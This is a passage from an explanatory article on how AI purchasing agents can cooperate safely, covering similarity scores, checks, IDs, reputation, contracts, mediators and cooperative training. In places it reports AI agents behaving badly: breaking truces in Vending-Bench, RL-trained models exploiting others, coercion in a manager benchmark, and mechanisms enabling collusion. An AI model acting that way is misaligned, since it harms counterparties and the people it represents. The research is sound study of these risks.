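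The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. When the researchers used the average payoffs to simulate selection, populations in the prisoner's dilemma could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive agents. In the game Coins, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. Readable programs therefore did not ensure that honest agents prevailed in these tests, which used only one model and ten runs of each pairing.

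### Cooperating with agents that seem similar

Some agents may be able to see only how similar they are to their counterpart. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and four colleagues studied programs that receive a single number measuring how much they differ. Such a program might cooperate if the difference is small and defect if it is large, which is less strict than cooperating only with exact copies. This works if a principal that makes its program less cooperative also increases the measured difference, because the counterpart then responds by defecting.

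Similarity can also give an agent a more controversial reason to cooperate. If two agents nearly always choose alike, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will too. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes this evidence into account. An agent that follows causal decision theory ignores it and defects, because its choice doesn't cause the other's.

Suppose the counterpart makes the same choice as the agent with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 3s points and defecting earns 1, so an evidential reasoner cooperates if s is above 1/3. If the counterpart instead makes the opposite choice with probability 1 − s, defecting earns s + 5(1 − s), so the reasoner cooperates only if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. The agent can't tell from a similarity score alone which assumption is right.

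Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, every model but GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six of the nine always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no control over the other agent's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

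In their recorded reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability that the other agent would choose as they did. They mostly justified cooperation as a way to maximise their own payoff and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players.

A score can protect an agent only if it predicts how the counterpart will act, and the models mostly failed to check whether it did. Kundu and colleagues told five of them where the score supposedly came from, such as a personality test, moral dilemmas or a set of random coin tosses. The source made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score was random. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally ignored random scores, though they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

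The researchers also calculated real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These scores were low, and the models captured only about 2% of the possible gains from cooperation. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they captured about 62%, even though their answers were no more alike than before.

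Each of these models was either willing to cooperate at high scores or consistently defected, and none was trying to cheat. A dishonest seller could exploit the same habit by claiming to run the same model as the buyer, or by imitating that model's style of reasoning. Even a true claim would not be enough to justify cooperating, because two copies of a model can have opposite instructions.

### What a check is worth

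Whether an agent reads code, runs a simulation or compares similarity, its check will sometimes be wrong. The earlier calculation for a single pump deal, with a share q of honest sellers and 2 points for walking away, assumed a perfect check. Suppose instead that the check passes a share a of the cheats (false acceptances), fails a share r of the honest sellers (false rejections) and costs c. A buyer that pays only sellers that pass earns, on average,

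2 + q(1 − r) − 2a(1 − q) − c.

Compared with walking away, the buyer gains 1 point from each honest seller that passes the check and loses 2 from each cheat that passes. The table compares the buyer's best result without a check, from either paying everyone or always walking away, with the results of a perfect check and of one that misjudges 12% of honest sellers and 12% of cheats. That is about the error rate of o4-mini in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test. The table leaves out the cost of checking.

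| Honest sellers | Best without a check | Perfect check | Check with 12% errors | Most the imperfect check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.85 (pay) | 2.95 | 2.82 | Nothing |
| 80% | 2.40 (pay) | 2.80 | 2.66 | 0.26 |
| 67% | 2.00 (either) | 2.67 | 2.51 | 0.51 |
| 40% | 2.00 (leave) | 2.40 | 2.21 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 2.00 (leave) | 2.20 | 1.98 | Nothing |

Checking a seller helps most when the buyer would otherwise have no good reason to choose between paying and leaving. If nearly all sellers are honest, the buyer loses more by rejecting good deals than it saves by catching the few cheats. If hardly any are honest, too many of the sellers that pass the check are cheats.

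The table assumes a fixed share of honest sellers, but a check can also discourage cheating. If a rejected seller also gets 2 points elsewhere, a cheat averages 2 + 3a and an honest seller 3 − r. Honest sellers do at least as well as cheats if 3a + r ≤ 1. With both error rates at 12%, the left side is 0.48, so even this unreliable check makes cheats earn less than honest sellers.

Checking deters cheating only while buyers keep doing it. Once more than about 94% of sellers are honest, each buyer earns more by skipping the imperfect check, so cheating becomes profitable again. A developer that controls many copies of an agent can prevent this by making them check deals at random. If the check is wrong 12% of the time, the copies would have to check about 79% of deals to keep cheating unprofitable. The developer also has to expect that sellers will learn which programs pass, and that the rate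 of false acceptances will rise over time as a result.

Checks matter much less in a long relationship. In a ten-round match, a perfect check would raise tit-for-tat's total against a permanent defector only from 9 points to 10, and would add nothing against another tit-for-tat player. If 90% of counterparts play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, the check would raise the average score per match from 27.9 points to 28. An unconditional cooperator would gain 10 points from the check for each defector it meets.

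False rejections, however, become more harmful. An agent that defects throughout against a tit-for-tat player earns 14 points instead of 30, so one false rejection loses as many points as catching 16 defectors saves. If 90% of players use tit-for-tat, even a free check that catches every defector does harm if it wrongly rejects more than about 0.7% of the tit-for-tat players. A check that misjudges 12% of each type would lower the agent's score by about 1.6 points per match. If a seller fails the check, a purchasing agent that expects to place many orders with it should usually start with a small order rather than refuse to trade.

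## Identity, reputation, contracts and mediators

A purchasing agent will rarely be able to read the code that decides whether a seller ships what it promised. It can still find out who runs the seller's agent, what software that agent uses, how it treated earlier buyers and what it would have to pay for cheating. But relying on this information instead of a full inspection requires the buyer to trust someone else.

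| Substitute | What the buyer's agent checks | Whom it must trust | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which agent this is and who answers for it | The issuer | A cheat borrows an honest agent's identifier |
| Hardware attestation | Which software the machine is running | The chip's manufacturer | A good model has bad instructions |
| Conditional disclosure | A private fact, such as a price limit | Whoever vouches for the fact | The principal gave its agent a false limit |
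| Reputation | Past dealings with others | The people who report them | A cheat returns under a new name |
| Mediator | The mediator's published rule | The mediator | The mediator doesn't control the goods |
| Contract | What a cheat would owe | Whoever settles disputes | Nobody can make the cheat pay |

### Agent identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one session with one user. Identifying the model alone would not be enough, because two instances of a model can have different instructions, and an attacker may have hijacked one of them. An ID combines a unique identifier with other information, such as safety certificates, a list of past incidents and links to any agents that created the instance.

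The buyer's agent can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it in transit, its stated author wrote it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the author is trustworthy. Encryption, digital signatures and standards that tie an ID to an agent's messages can help with the first three conditions. Cryptography can't establish that the author is trustworthy, and Chan and colleagues leave that question aside. Even an honest author's ID can be out of date. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

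IDs also fail when owners lend them. A cheat might pay to use an honest seller's ID, although the seller would risk its reputation by lending it. Thieves can steal IDs too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that some IDs would depend on certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, and would share their security weaknesses.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Banning a seller's local identifier from one marketplace does not warn buyers elsewhere.

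People who run agents on their own machines have no company to issue IDs for them. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. That would keep small users from being excluded, but if the service gave an ID to anyone who asked, a cheat could get a new one after every deal. An ID is little help in predicting whether an agent will cooperate. It is most useful for connecting the agent to a record of its behaviour and to someone who must answer for it.

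### Attestation by trusted hardware

A seller can claim to run a well-tested model but run a different one. Some processors can provide evidence, called attestation, of what software they are running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software, which changes if any part of the software changes, and signs the fingerprint with a key that only the chip holds. The buyer's agent checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprint with one that the model's developer has published. It also sends a random number for the chip to sign, so that the seller can't reuse an old signature.

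The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical security, even though the chip may be in the seller's building. Researchers have extracted secret keys from commercial chips of this kind.

Even perfect attestation shows only which model is running, not how it will behave. The seller could run the approved model with an instruction to substitute cheaper parts. The fingerprint can also cover the agent's standing instructions, but not messages it has yet to receive. And an honest agent can't stop a warehouse worker from packing scrap. According to the result by Duclaux and colleagues described earlier, evidence can support cooperation in a single deal only if it would change if the seller switched to cheating. The fingerprint of a model's weights would often stay the same.

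Attestation is more useful for a short program that makes the decision itself. The buyer's agent can read the program, and the chip can then show that the machine is running that same code. The program must also control something valuable, such as the payment, or the seller can ignore its decision.

### Revealing a secret only to a committed counterpart

Some deals fail because an honest agent can't safely reveal what it knows. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries close to war over territory. The first offers a division of the land but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. If the second is strong, it could prove this by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover the weak point in its defences, which the first could then attack. So it refuses them. If the first country thinks the second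 is probably weak, it offers too little land, and they fight a war they could have avoided.

Conditional disclosure can solve this problem, unlike unconditional disclosure. The second country would reveal its secrets only to a counterpart that had already bound itself to accept a fair division and not to attack.

The two agents haggling over pumps have a similar problem. The manufacturer will pay up to $120 a pump and the seller will accept $90, but whichever agent reveals its limit first may end up with a price close to it. Suppose each agent submits a program with this rule: "If your program follows the same rule, I will reveal my limit and accept the midpoint. Otherwise I will reveal nothing." The agents then settle on $105, and neither has revealed its limit to a counterpart that could exploit it.

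DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such programs can reach any feasible outcome that leaves each agent at least as well off as if the others had tried to punish it. These outcomes include efficient deals that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out for ordinary bargaining. The practical version of their program extends Oesterheld's simulator, which occasionally cooperates unconditionally. Similarly, their program occasionally reveals its secret unconditionally, so a cheat can exploit it slightly.

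Reading a program could expose the secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed computing environment, where they can inspect each other but report only what both programs agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

They acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough, or able to bind themselves firmly enough, for this to work. The theorem also assumes that agents can't disclose false facts. A manufacturer could falsely tell its agent that the limit is $100, and the agent would accurately disclose that instruction. The midpoint would fall to $95, saving the manufacturer $2,000 on 200 pumps.

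### What payment protocols certified in 2026

Payment companies have made more progress with agents' identity than with evidence about their behaviour. Visa, Mastercard and the payments firm Ant International launched a Know-Your-Agent framework in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026), it sets common standards for identifying and verifying agents that buy things for users. Card networks and digital wallets can use it to recognise trusted agents while keeping their own risk controls.

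A month earlier, Visa and Mastercard had joined Rain, a company that builds payment technology for stablecoins, and about two dozen other firms in the Agentic Payments Alliance. Adams (2026), in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, reports that the alliance aims to standardise authorisation and other kinds of risk management. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses a digitally signed "mandate" to record what the user has allowed the agent to buy. Mastercard's *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026) presents Agent Pay for Machines, a product for agents that pay other agents.

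These systems overlap, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will dominate. A purchasing agent may therefore need to support several.

Identity and authorisation checks protect a seller from an impostor with a stolen card, and a manufacturer from an agent that exceeds its budget, but they don't show that the seller will ship working pumps. A criminal can have a verified agent and full authority to sell scrap. Many people also want a final say over purchases, which no protocol provides. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that consumers remain hesitant to let agents spend their money without one.

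### How reputation replaces a long relationship

Tit-for-tat works because a cheated buyer can retaliate in the next round. With a reputation system, other buyers can retaliate instead, so a seller may have reason to be honest even if it never meets the same buyer twice. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity.

The information has to spread widely enough. Suppose a seller expects another deal with probability w, always with a new buyer, and each buyer learns of its past cheating with probability q. With the customary payoffs, an honest seller earns 3 points per deal. A seller that always cheats earns 5 in its first deal and then 5 − 4q on average, because informed buyers defect and leave it with 1. Honesty pays if

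q × w ≥ 1/2.

If every buyer hears about the cheating, w must be at least 1/2, the same threshold as for permanent retaliation by a single buyer. If w is 0.9, at least 56% of buyers must hear about it.

A reputation system also needs a rule for judging conduct. The simplest is image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced in 1998. An agent's score rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects, and others cooperate only with agents whose score is high enough. But image scoring also penalises justified retaliation. If a buyer withholds payment from a known cheat, the buyer's score falls. An honest seller that sees only the score may then refuse to deal with the buyer, which lowers the seller's score too.

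Under the economist Robert Sugden's standing rule, an agent loses its good standing if it defects against an agent in good standing, but not if it defects against one that has lost it. Tewolde and colleagues use a strict version, in which an agent never regains its standing, to prove that reputation can sustain cooperation. A milder version lets an agent regain its standing by cooperating while others punish it, much as contrite tit-for-tat does.

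The standing rule needs more information than image scoring. To judge whether a buyer's defection was justified, an agent has to know the seller's standing at the time, which depends on how the seller treated its earlier counterparts. Tewolde and colleagues cite evidence that people mostly rely on simpler rules, like image scoring.

Both rules depend on honest reports, which can be hard to get. Friedman and Resnick (2001) report in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that eBay's founder had to urge users to post negative feedback when a trade deserved it. Users apparently feared that the other side would retaliate in kind. After one botched sale, a seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a bad review.

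### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

A bad reputation deters cheating only if the cheat can't easily get rid of it. Friedman and Resnick studied what happens when players can freely change their names. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma with random partners, and everyone can see the full record attached to each name. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

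When names are permanent, players can trust newcomers and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if players can change names easily, a cheater can take a new one and be trusted as a newcomer. Everyone could instead agree to defect forever once anyone defects, but then one accidental defection would end cooperation for the whole population.

The solution that still works when players make mistakes is to treat newcomers badly. When a newcomer meets a veteran with a clean record, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Suppose 10% of players leave after each round, newcomers replace them, and veterans defect against newcomers with probability d.

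- A newcomer meets a veteran 90% of the time and loses 2 points whenever the veteran defects, so it averages 1 − 1.8d.
- A veteran meets a newcomer 10% of the time and gains 1 point whenever it defects, so it averages 1 + 0.1d.
- A veteran that cheats another veteran gains 1 point now. With probability 0.9 it is still playing in the next round, where starting again as a newcomer costs it 1.9d.

Cheating gives no advantage if 0.9 × 1.9d ≥ 1, so d must be at least 0.585. At d = 0.585, newcomers average −0.05 points in their first round, slightly worse than mutual defection, and veterans average 1.06. The population averages 0.947 points, so free names reduce the gains from cooperation by about 5%.

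Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than distrusting newcomers. Veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to start again under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to move points from newcomers to veterans. When new names are free, distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable, even if every newcomer is honest.

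In trade, dues are usually milder than outright cheating. Friedman and Resnick mention new eBay sellers who accepted lower prices, and card traders without a reputation who had to send their cards first. A purchasing agent could similarly ask an unknown seller for a discount or for delivery before payment. A small first order limits the buyer's risk, but Friedman and Resnick find such slow starts less efficient. A small order gives up some worthwhile trade, while a discount only moves money from one firm to the other.

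An entry fee would make new names expensive, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can also exclude honest players who are poor. Suppose a rich player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one does. With the numbers above, deterring the rich player takes a fee of about 111 points, while a poor player can expect to earn only 10 in its whole time in the game. A refundable deposit is fairer to honest players, but some authority has to decide who forfeits it.

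Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one permanent pseudonym for each marketplace. A blind signature lets the issuer confirm that someone has never had a pseudonym there without learning which pseudonym they receive. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never sees. Anyone who refuses a permanent pseudonym can still take part, but others have good reason to distrust them.

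One person can run thousands of agents, so the limit on identities has to apply to the principal. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggests giving each human principal a single root credential and making it possible to tell which agents share a principal. A determined cheat might still recruit other people to register, or set up several companies.

### A contract and a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma

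A contract changes the payoffs of the deal itself, whereas reputation changes what happens afterwards. Suppose the buyer's and seller's agents sign a contract under which an agent that defects while the other cooperates must give the other 3 points. The table shows the new payoffs, with the buyer's first.

| | Seller's agent cooperates | Seller's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
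| **Buyer's agent defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns the buyer's agent 3 points whatever the seller does, while defecting earns 2 or 1. The same is true for the seller's agent, so cooperation is the dominant move for both. Any payment above 2 points has this effect, because a cheat then keeps less than the 3 points it would earn by cooperating. The payment protects the victim, as insurance did in the earlier example, and deters the cheat, as a fine did, so an unconditional cooperator would be safe under this contract.

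Each agent can let a mediator choose its move or choose for itself. The mediator publishes its rule in advance. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects on that agent's behalf. This resembles the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, except that a third party applies the rule. The table shows the buyer's payoffs.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent delegates | Seller's agent cooperates on its own | Seller's agent defects on its own |
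|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperates on its own** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defects on its own** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator never earns less than acting alone, and it earns more when the other side also delegates. The mediator must follow its rule and control the actual moves. A marketplace could do this by holding both the payment and the pumps. If it only advised the two agents, either could ignore the advice and cheat.

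### How well language models use these mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in CoopEval, a benchmark they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which they counted as two of their six models. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four dilemmas:

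- **Prisoner's dilemma:** as before, but with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **Public goods:** three players each decide whether to pay in 1 point, and the shared pot grows by half.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. Both start from the lower price, but the cheaper seller gains $2 and the dearer one loses $2.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

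Every model played in every combination with the others. In the repetition and reputation games, play continued after each round with probability 0.8, and models saw the last three rounds. One version of reputation showed models only how their counterpart had acted in its recent games. A fuller version also showed the records of the counterpart's past partners and of those partners' partners. In the mediation and contract games, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, all the models voted, and they played under the winning proposal.

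In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.992 |
| Reputation | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | Not tested |
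| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.999 |

As noted earlier, only GPT-4o cooperated much without a mechanism. Reasoning made no difference to the newer models.

The large differences are surprising because in theory all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can make that outcome an equilibrium. This holds for repetition and reputation only if another round is likely enough, and the proof for reputation uses the fuller record. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that models will find the better equilibrium or that they will expect others to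 choose it.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators did well because they were easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator, a model mainly has to decide whether to delegate. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. With reputation, a model has to interpret a history and guess what others will conclude from it. Models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their reputation decisions, and the fuller record lowered cooperation further.

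The models also treated newcomers in a way that Friedman and Resnick warn against. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against agents that had just defected. An agent with any record would have gained by taking a new name. Jung and colleagues found that models favour strangers with good records, which is compatible with this result because they compared good records with bad ones, not with blank ones.

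Contracts had the highest average payoff, but payoffs were uneven across agents. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would get from full cooperation, because contracts can transfer points from other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice under contracts. A developer choosing a mechanism for its own customers would need to look at each agent's payoff as well as the average.

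The last column shows the results after simulated selection. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o and cooperation nearly vanished. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed the models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost complete. This is encouraging, but the simulation included only the same six models, so no new agent designed to exploit the survivors could enter. The researchers couldn't run this test for reputation, where partners changed every round.

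Tewolde cautions that the benchmark compares particular implementations, not families of mechanisms. The voting procedure may explain much of the success of mediation and contracts, and reputation may have done worse because the models had no shared rule, such as standing, for judging a record. A marketplace that shows a simple rating could get better results than one that shows raw histories.

"Cooperation" in these games also leaves out the effects on third parties. In the traveller's dilemma, the cooperative outcome is for both sellers to charge $5, which customers might consider price-fixing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms like these could support collusion.

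### Who makes a cheat pay

In CoopEval, software made every payment that a contract required, but real agents need someone to decide who cheated and to collect the money. Talk alone doesn't help, because defecting still earns more when nobody enforces a promise. Agents in the business simulation Vending-Bench have broken truces with each other.

Weak enforcement makes the necessary payment larger. If a cheat pays only with probability p, the payment must exceed 2/p points to deter cheating. That threshold is 4 points if half of cheats pay and 20 if a tenth do, which is far more than a cheat earns from the deal. Large payments also tempt honest parties to lie. A buyer who could collect 20 points by claiming that good pumps were scrap would gain 2 points on average from a false claim that succeeded one time in ten.

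Courts can enforce a contract only against the firms behind the agents, because the agents own nothing. A buyer therefore needs an identifier that links the seller's agent to a principal with assets, preferably in a country whose courts the buyer can use. Even then, a lawsuit over a $21,000 order of pumps may cost more than it recovers.

For small deals, a marketplace can enforce terms more cheaply by holding the payment until delivery or taking a deposit from each side. Friedman and Resnick note that this kind of escrow still adds significant transaction costs. They also warn that insurance against fraud creates moral hazard, since insured traders have less reason to be careful. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources recommends that organisations whose agents share an environment agree before deployment on a process for resolving disputes. In open environments, identity registers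 and reputation systems could partly replace such a process, but they are not yet widely established.

A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically, removes the need to chase payment. It can pay a seller when a courier reports delivery, but someone still has to check that the package contains what was ordered. Digital goods are easier to check because a program can run agreed tests on software before paying for it. Smart contracts could also enforce agreements that courts normally would not, such as price fixing, by fining a seller that lowers its price.

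## Training a disposition into a model

Contracts and mediators change an agent's situation. A developer can also change the agent itself by deciding how it should treat counterparts and training it to behave that way.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic describes the character it wants its Claude models to have in a document called Claude's constitution. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the constitution plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic counts itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users as Claude's principals. In the version published in January 2026, it tells Claude to treat instructions from an agent that is not a principal, such as a seller's agent, as information, not as commands. Claude should be courteous to other agents as long as they are courteous too, and may treat them with suspicion if they prove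 adversarial. When it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

This is closest to conditional cooperation, since Claude begins in good faith and changes its attitude if the counterpart misbehaves. Courtesy carries no financial risk, but paying for 200 pumps in advance puts $21,000 at risk, and Anthropic leaves that decision to Claude's judgement and its principal's instructions. The constitution also includes a little verification, because Claude should check important approvals that another agent passes on. For example, if a colleague's agent writes that the finance department has approved an advance payment, Claude should confirm this before paying.

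OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of them determines when an agent should cooperate with a counterpart. In the pump deal, faithfulness would mean getting the manufacturer what it wants, honesty would rule out invented quotes, and harm minimisation would count against joining a cartel. An agent could respect all five values while following any of the three dispositions, provided its principal had accepted the risk.

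Both companies rely on the model's judgement, whereas tit-for-tat fixes a move for every situation, so they need to test how the model behaves. Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 15 dimensions of adherence to the constitution in about 1,000 simulated conversations. On every dimension, it was the best of four Claude models or statistically tied for the best. But no dimension specifically covers the treatment of other agents, so these scores are weak evidence of how Claude would behave towards a supplier or a rival.

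Current training seems to prepare models better for some kinds of teamwork than others. Anthropic observed in 2026 that agents work together efficiently when they exchange prompts and results, but struggle when they have to treat each other as separate, long-lived peers with their own goals. Training a model to take orders as a subagent may also make it too deferential to peers.

### Why ordinary training drifts towards defection

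In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the buyer's agent cooperates with probability p and the seller's with probability q. With the customary payoffs, the buyer's agent expects to earn

1 + 4q − p − pq.

Raising p changes the buyer's payoff at a rate of −(1 + q), which is negative whatever the seller does. Training the buyer on its own payoff therefore lowers p, training the seller on its own payoff lowers q, and both agents end up defecting.

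In a repeated game, agents would earn more points by reciprocating, but they have to discover this. Suppose both start by cooperating at random half the time. Defecting then earns an average of 3 points a round and cooperating 1.5, and neither agent punishes the other for defecting. Training makes both defect more often, and soon they cooperate too rarely for either to learn that reciprocating earns more. This problem arises when both agents are still learning. Lerer and Peysakhovich's selfish learner did learn to cooperate with a partner that already punished cheating.

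Many language models cooperate before any such training. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* found that after ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas, the models became opportunistic and could exploit even advanced commercial models. A developer that rewards a purchasing agent only for its own profit could unintentionally get the same result.

### Learning that anticipates the counterpart's learning

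Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, usually shortened to LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to the counterpart's current policy. A LOLA learner first estimates how the counterpart's next training step will change that policy, and then aims for the best payoff after the step:

maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

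Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings of the two policies, V₁ and V₂ are the payoffs, and η is the size of the counterpart's learning step. The step depends on θ₁, so the learner can influence what its counterpart learns.

To see why this leads to reciprocity, suppose the buyer's agent cooperates with probability x after the seller cooperates and y after the seller defects. Both sides currently cooperate about half the time, and another round follows with probability 0.9. The seller gives up 1.5 points by cooperating now, but if there is another round, the probability that the buyer cooperates in it rises by x − y. The buyer's cooperation is worth 3.5 points to the seller, so the seller's expected gain is 0.9 × 3.5 × (x − y). This exceeds the 1.5 points given up when x − y is above about 0.48, and the seller's training will then push it towards cooperation.

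An ordinary learner treats the seller's policy as fixed, so it has no incentive to widen the difference between x and y. A LOLA learner does have an incentive, because it takes into account that a seller that is still learning will respond to a wider difference by cooperating more. The largest possible difference, x = 1 and y = 0, is tit-for-tat. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners ended close to mutual defection, while most LOLA learners learned something like tit-for-tat.

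The method doesn't help in a single deal, because there is no later round to respond in. It is also hard to apply to large models, because the learner needs the counterpart's parameters, or an estimate of them, and has to calculate how one model's learning depends on the other's. An agent that can shape what its counterpart learns might also teach it to accept extortion.

Advantage Alignment, introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024), achieves a similar effect with a simpler calculation. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage for the agent more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, which multiplies how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far by how much the agent's present action benefits the counterpart.

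The table applies a simplified version to a buyer's agent deciding whether to pay. This version counts only one earlier round, gives the added term a weight of 1, and again assumes that both sides cooperate half the time.

| Seller's last move | Benefit to the buyer then | Buyer's own advantage from paying now | Benefit to the seller now | Adjusted advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped good pumps | +1.75 | −0.75 | +1.75 | −0.75 + (1.75 × 1.75) = +2.31 |
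| Shipped scrap | −1.75 | −0.75 | +1.75 | −0.75 − (1.75 × 1.75) = −3.81 |

Ordinary training would use −0.75 in both cases and teach the agent never to pay. With the added term, the agent learns to pay after a good shipment but not after a bad one. The full algorithm includes all earlier rounds and gives the older ones less weight.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* adapts this method to language models. The researchers estimated an action's advantage by running a group of games from the same starting point and comparing each result with the group's average, which avoided training the second network normally required. The trained models earned higher joint payoffs than models with ordinary training in a range of dilemmas, including one that they could solve only by talking to each other. They were also robust against greedy agents.

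This is the best evidence that training can make a language model both cooperative and hard to exploit. But it comes from games with clear payoffs, where an agent can easily tell whether its counterpart has cooperated. A buyer's agent can judge this much less reliably when a seller ships a slightly cheaper part or blames a courier.

### Moral rewards and prosocial prompts

Another approach is to reward the conduct a developer wants, whatever payoff it earns. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small open model, Gemma 2, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with several such rewards. One was utilitarian and gave the agent the sum of both players' payoffs. Another was deontological, or rule-based, and penalised the agent for defecting against a counterpart that had cooperated in the previous round.

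These rewards favour different dispositions. Cooperating always raises the sum of the two payoffs, so a utilitarian agent should cooperate with everyone. A cheat can then take money from the agent's principal for as long as the relationship lasts. Under the rule against betrayal, a penalty of 3 points would cut the gain from cheating a recent cooperator from 5 points to 2, while defecting against a recent cheat carries no penalty. But the penalty alone gives the agent no reason to protect itself, so a developer who wants reciprocity has to combine it with the ordinary payoffs.

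Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Some of what it learned carried over to other games with two players and two moves. Those games closely resemble the prisoner's dilemma, so the result is only limited evidence that the training would carry over to a negotiation in which the agent must work out for itself what counts as betrayal.

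A prosocial prompt requires no training. Pal and colleagues found that adding one sentence against exploiting anyone made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o cooperate every time. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar effect in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests AI systems that manage other AI systems. A clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation across the models tested.

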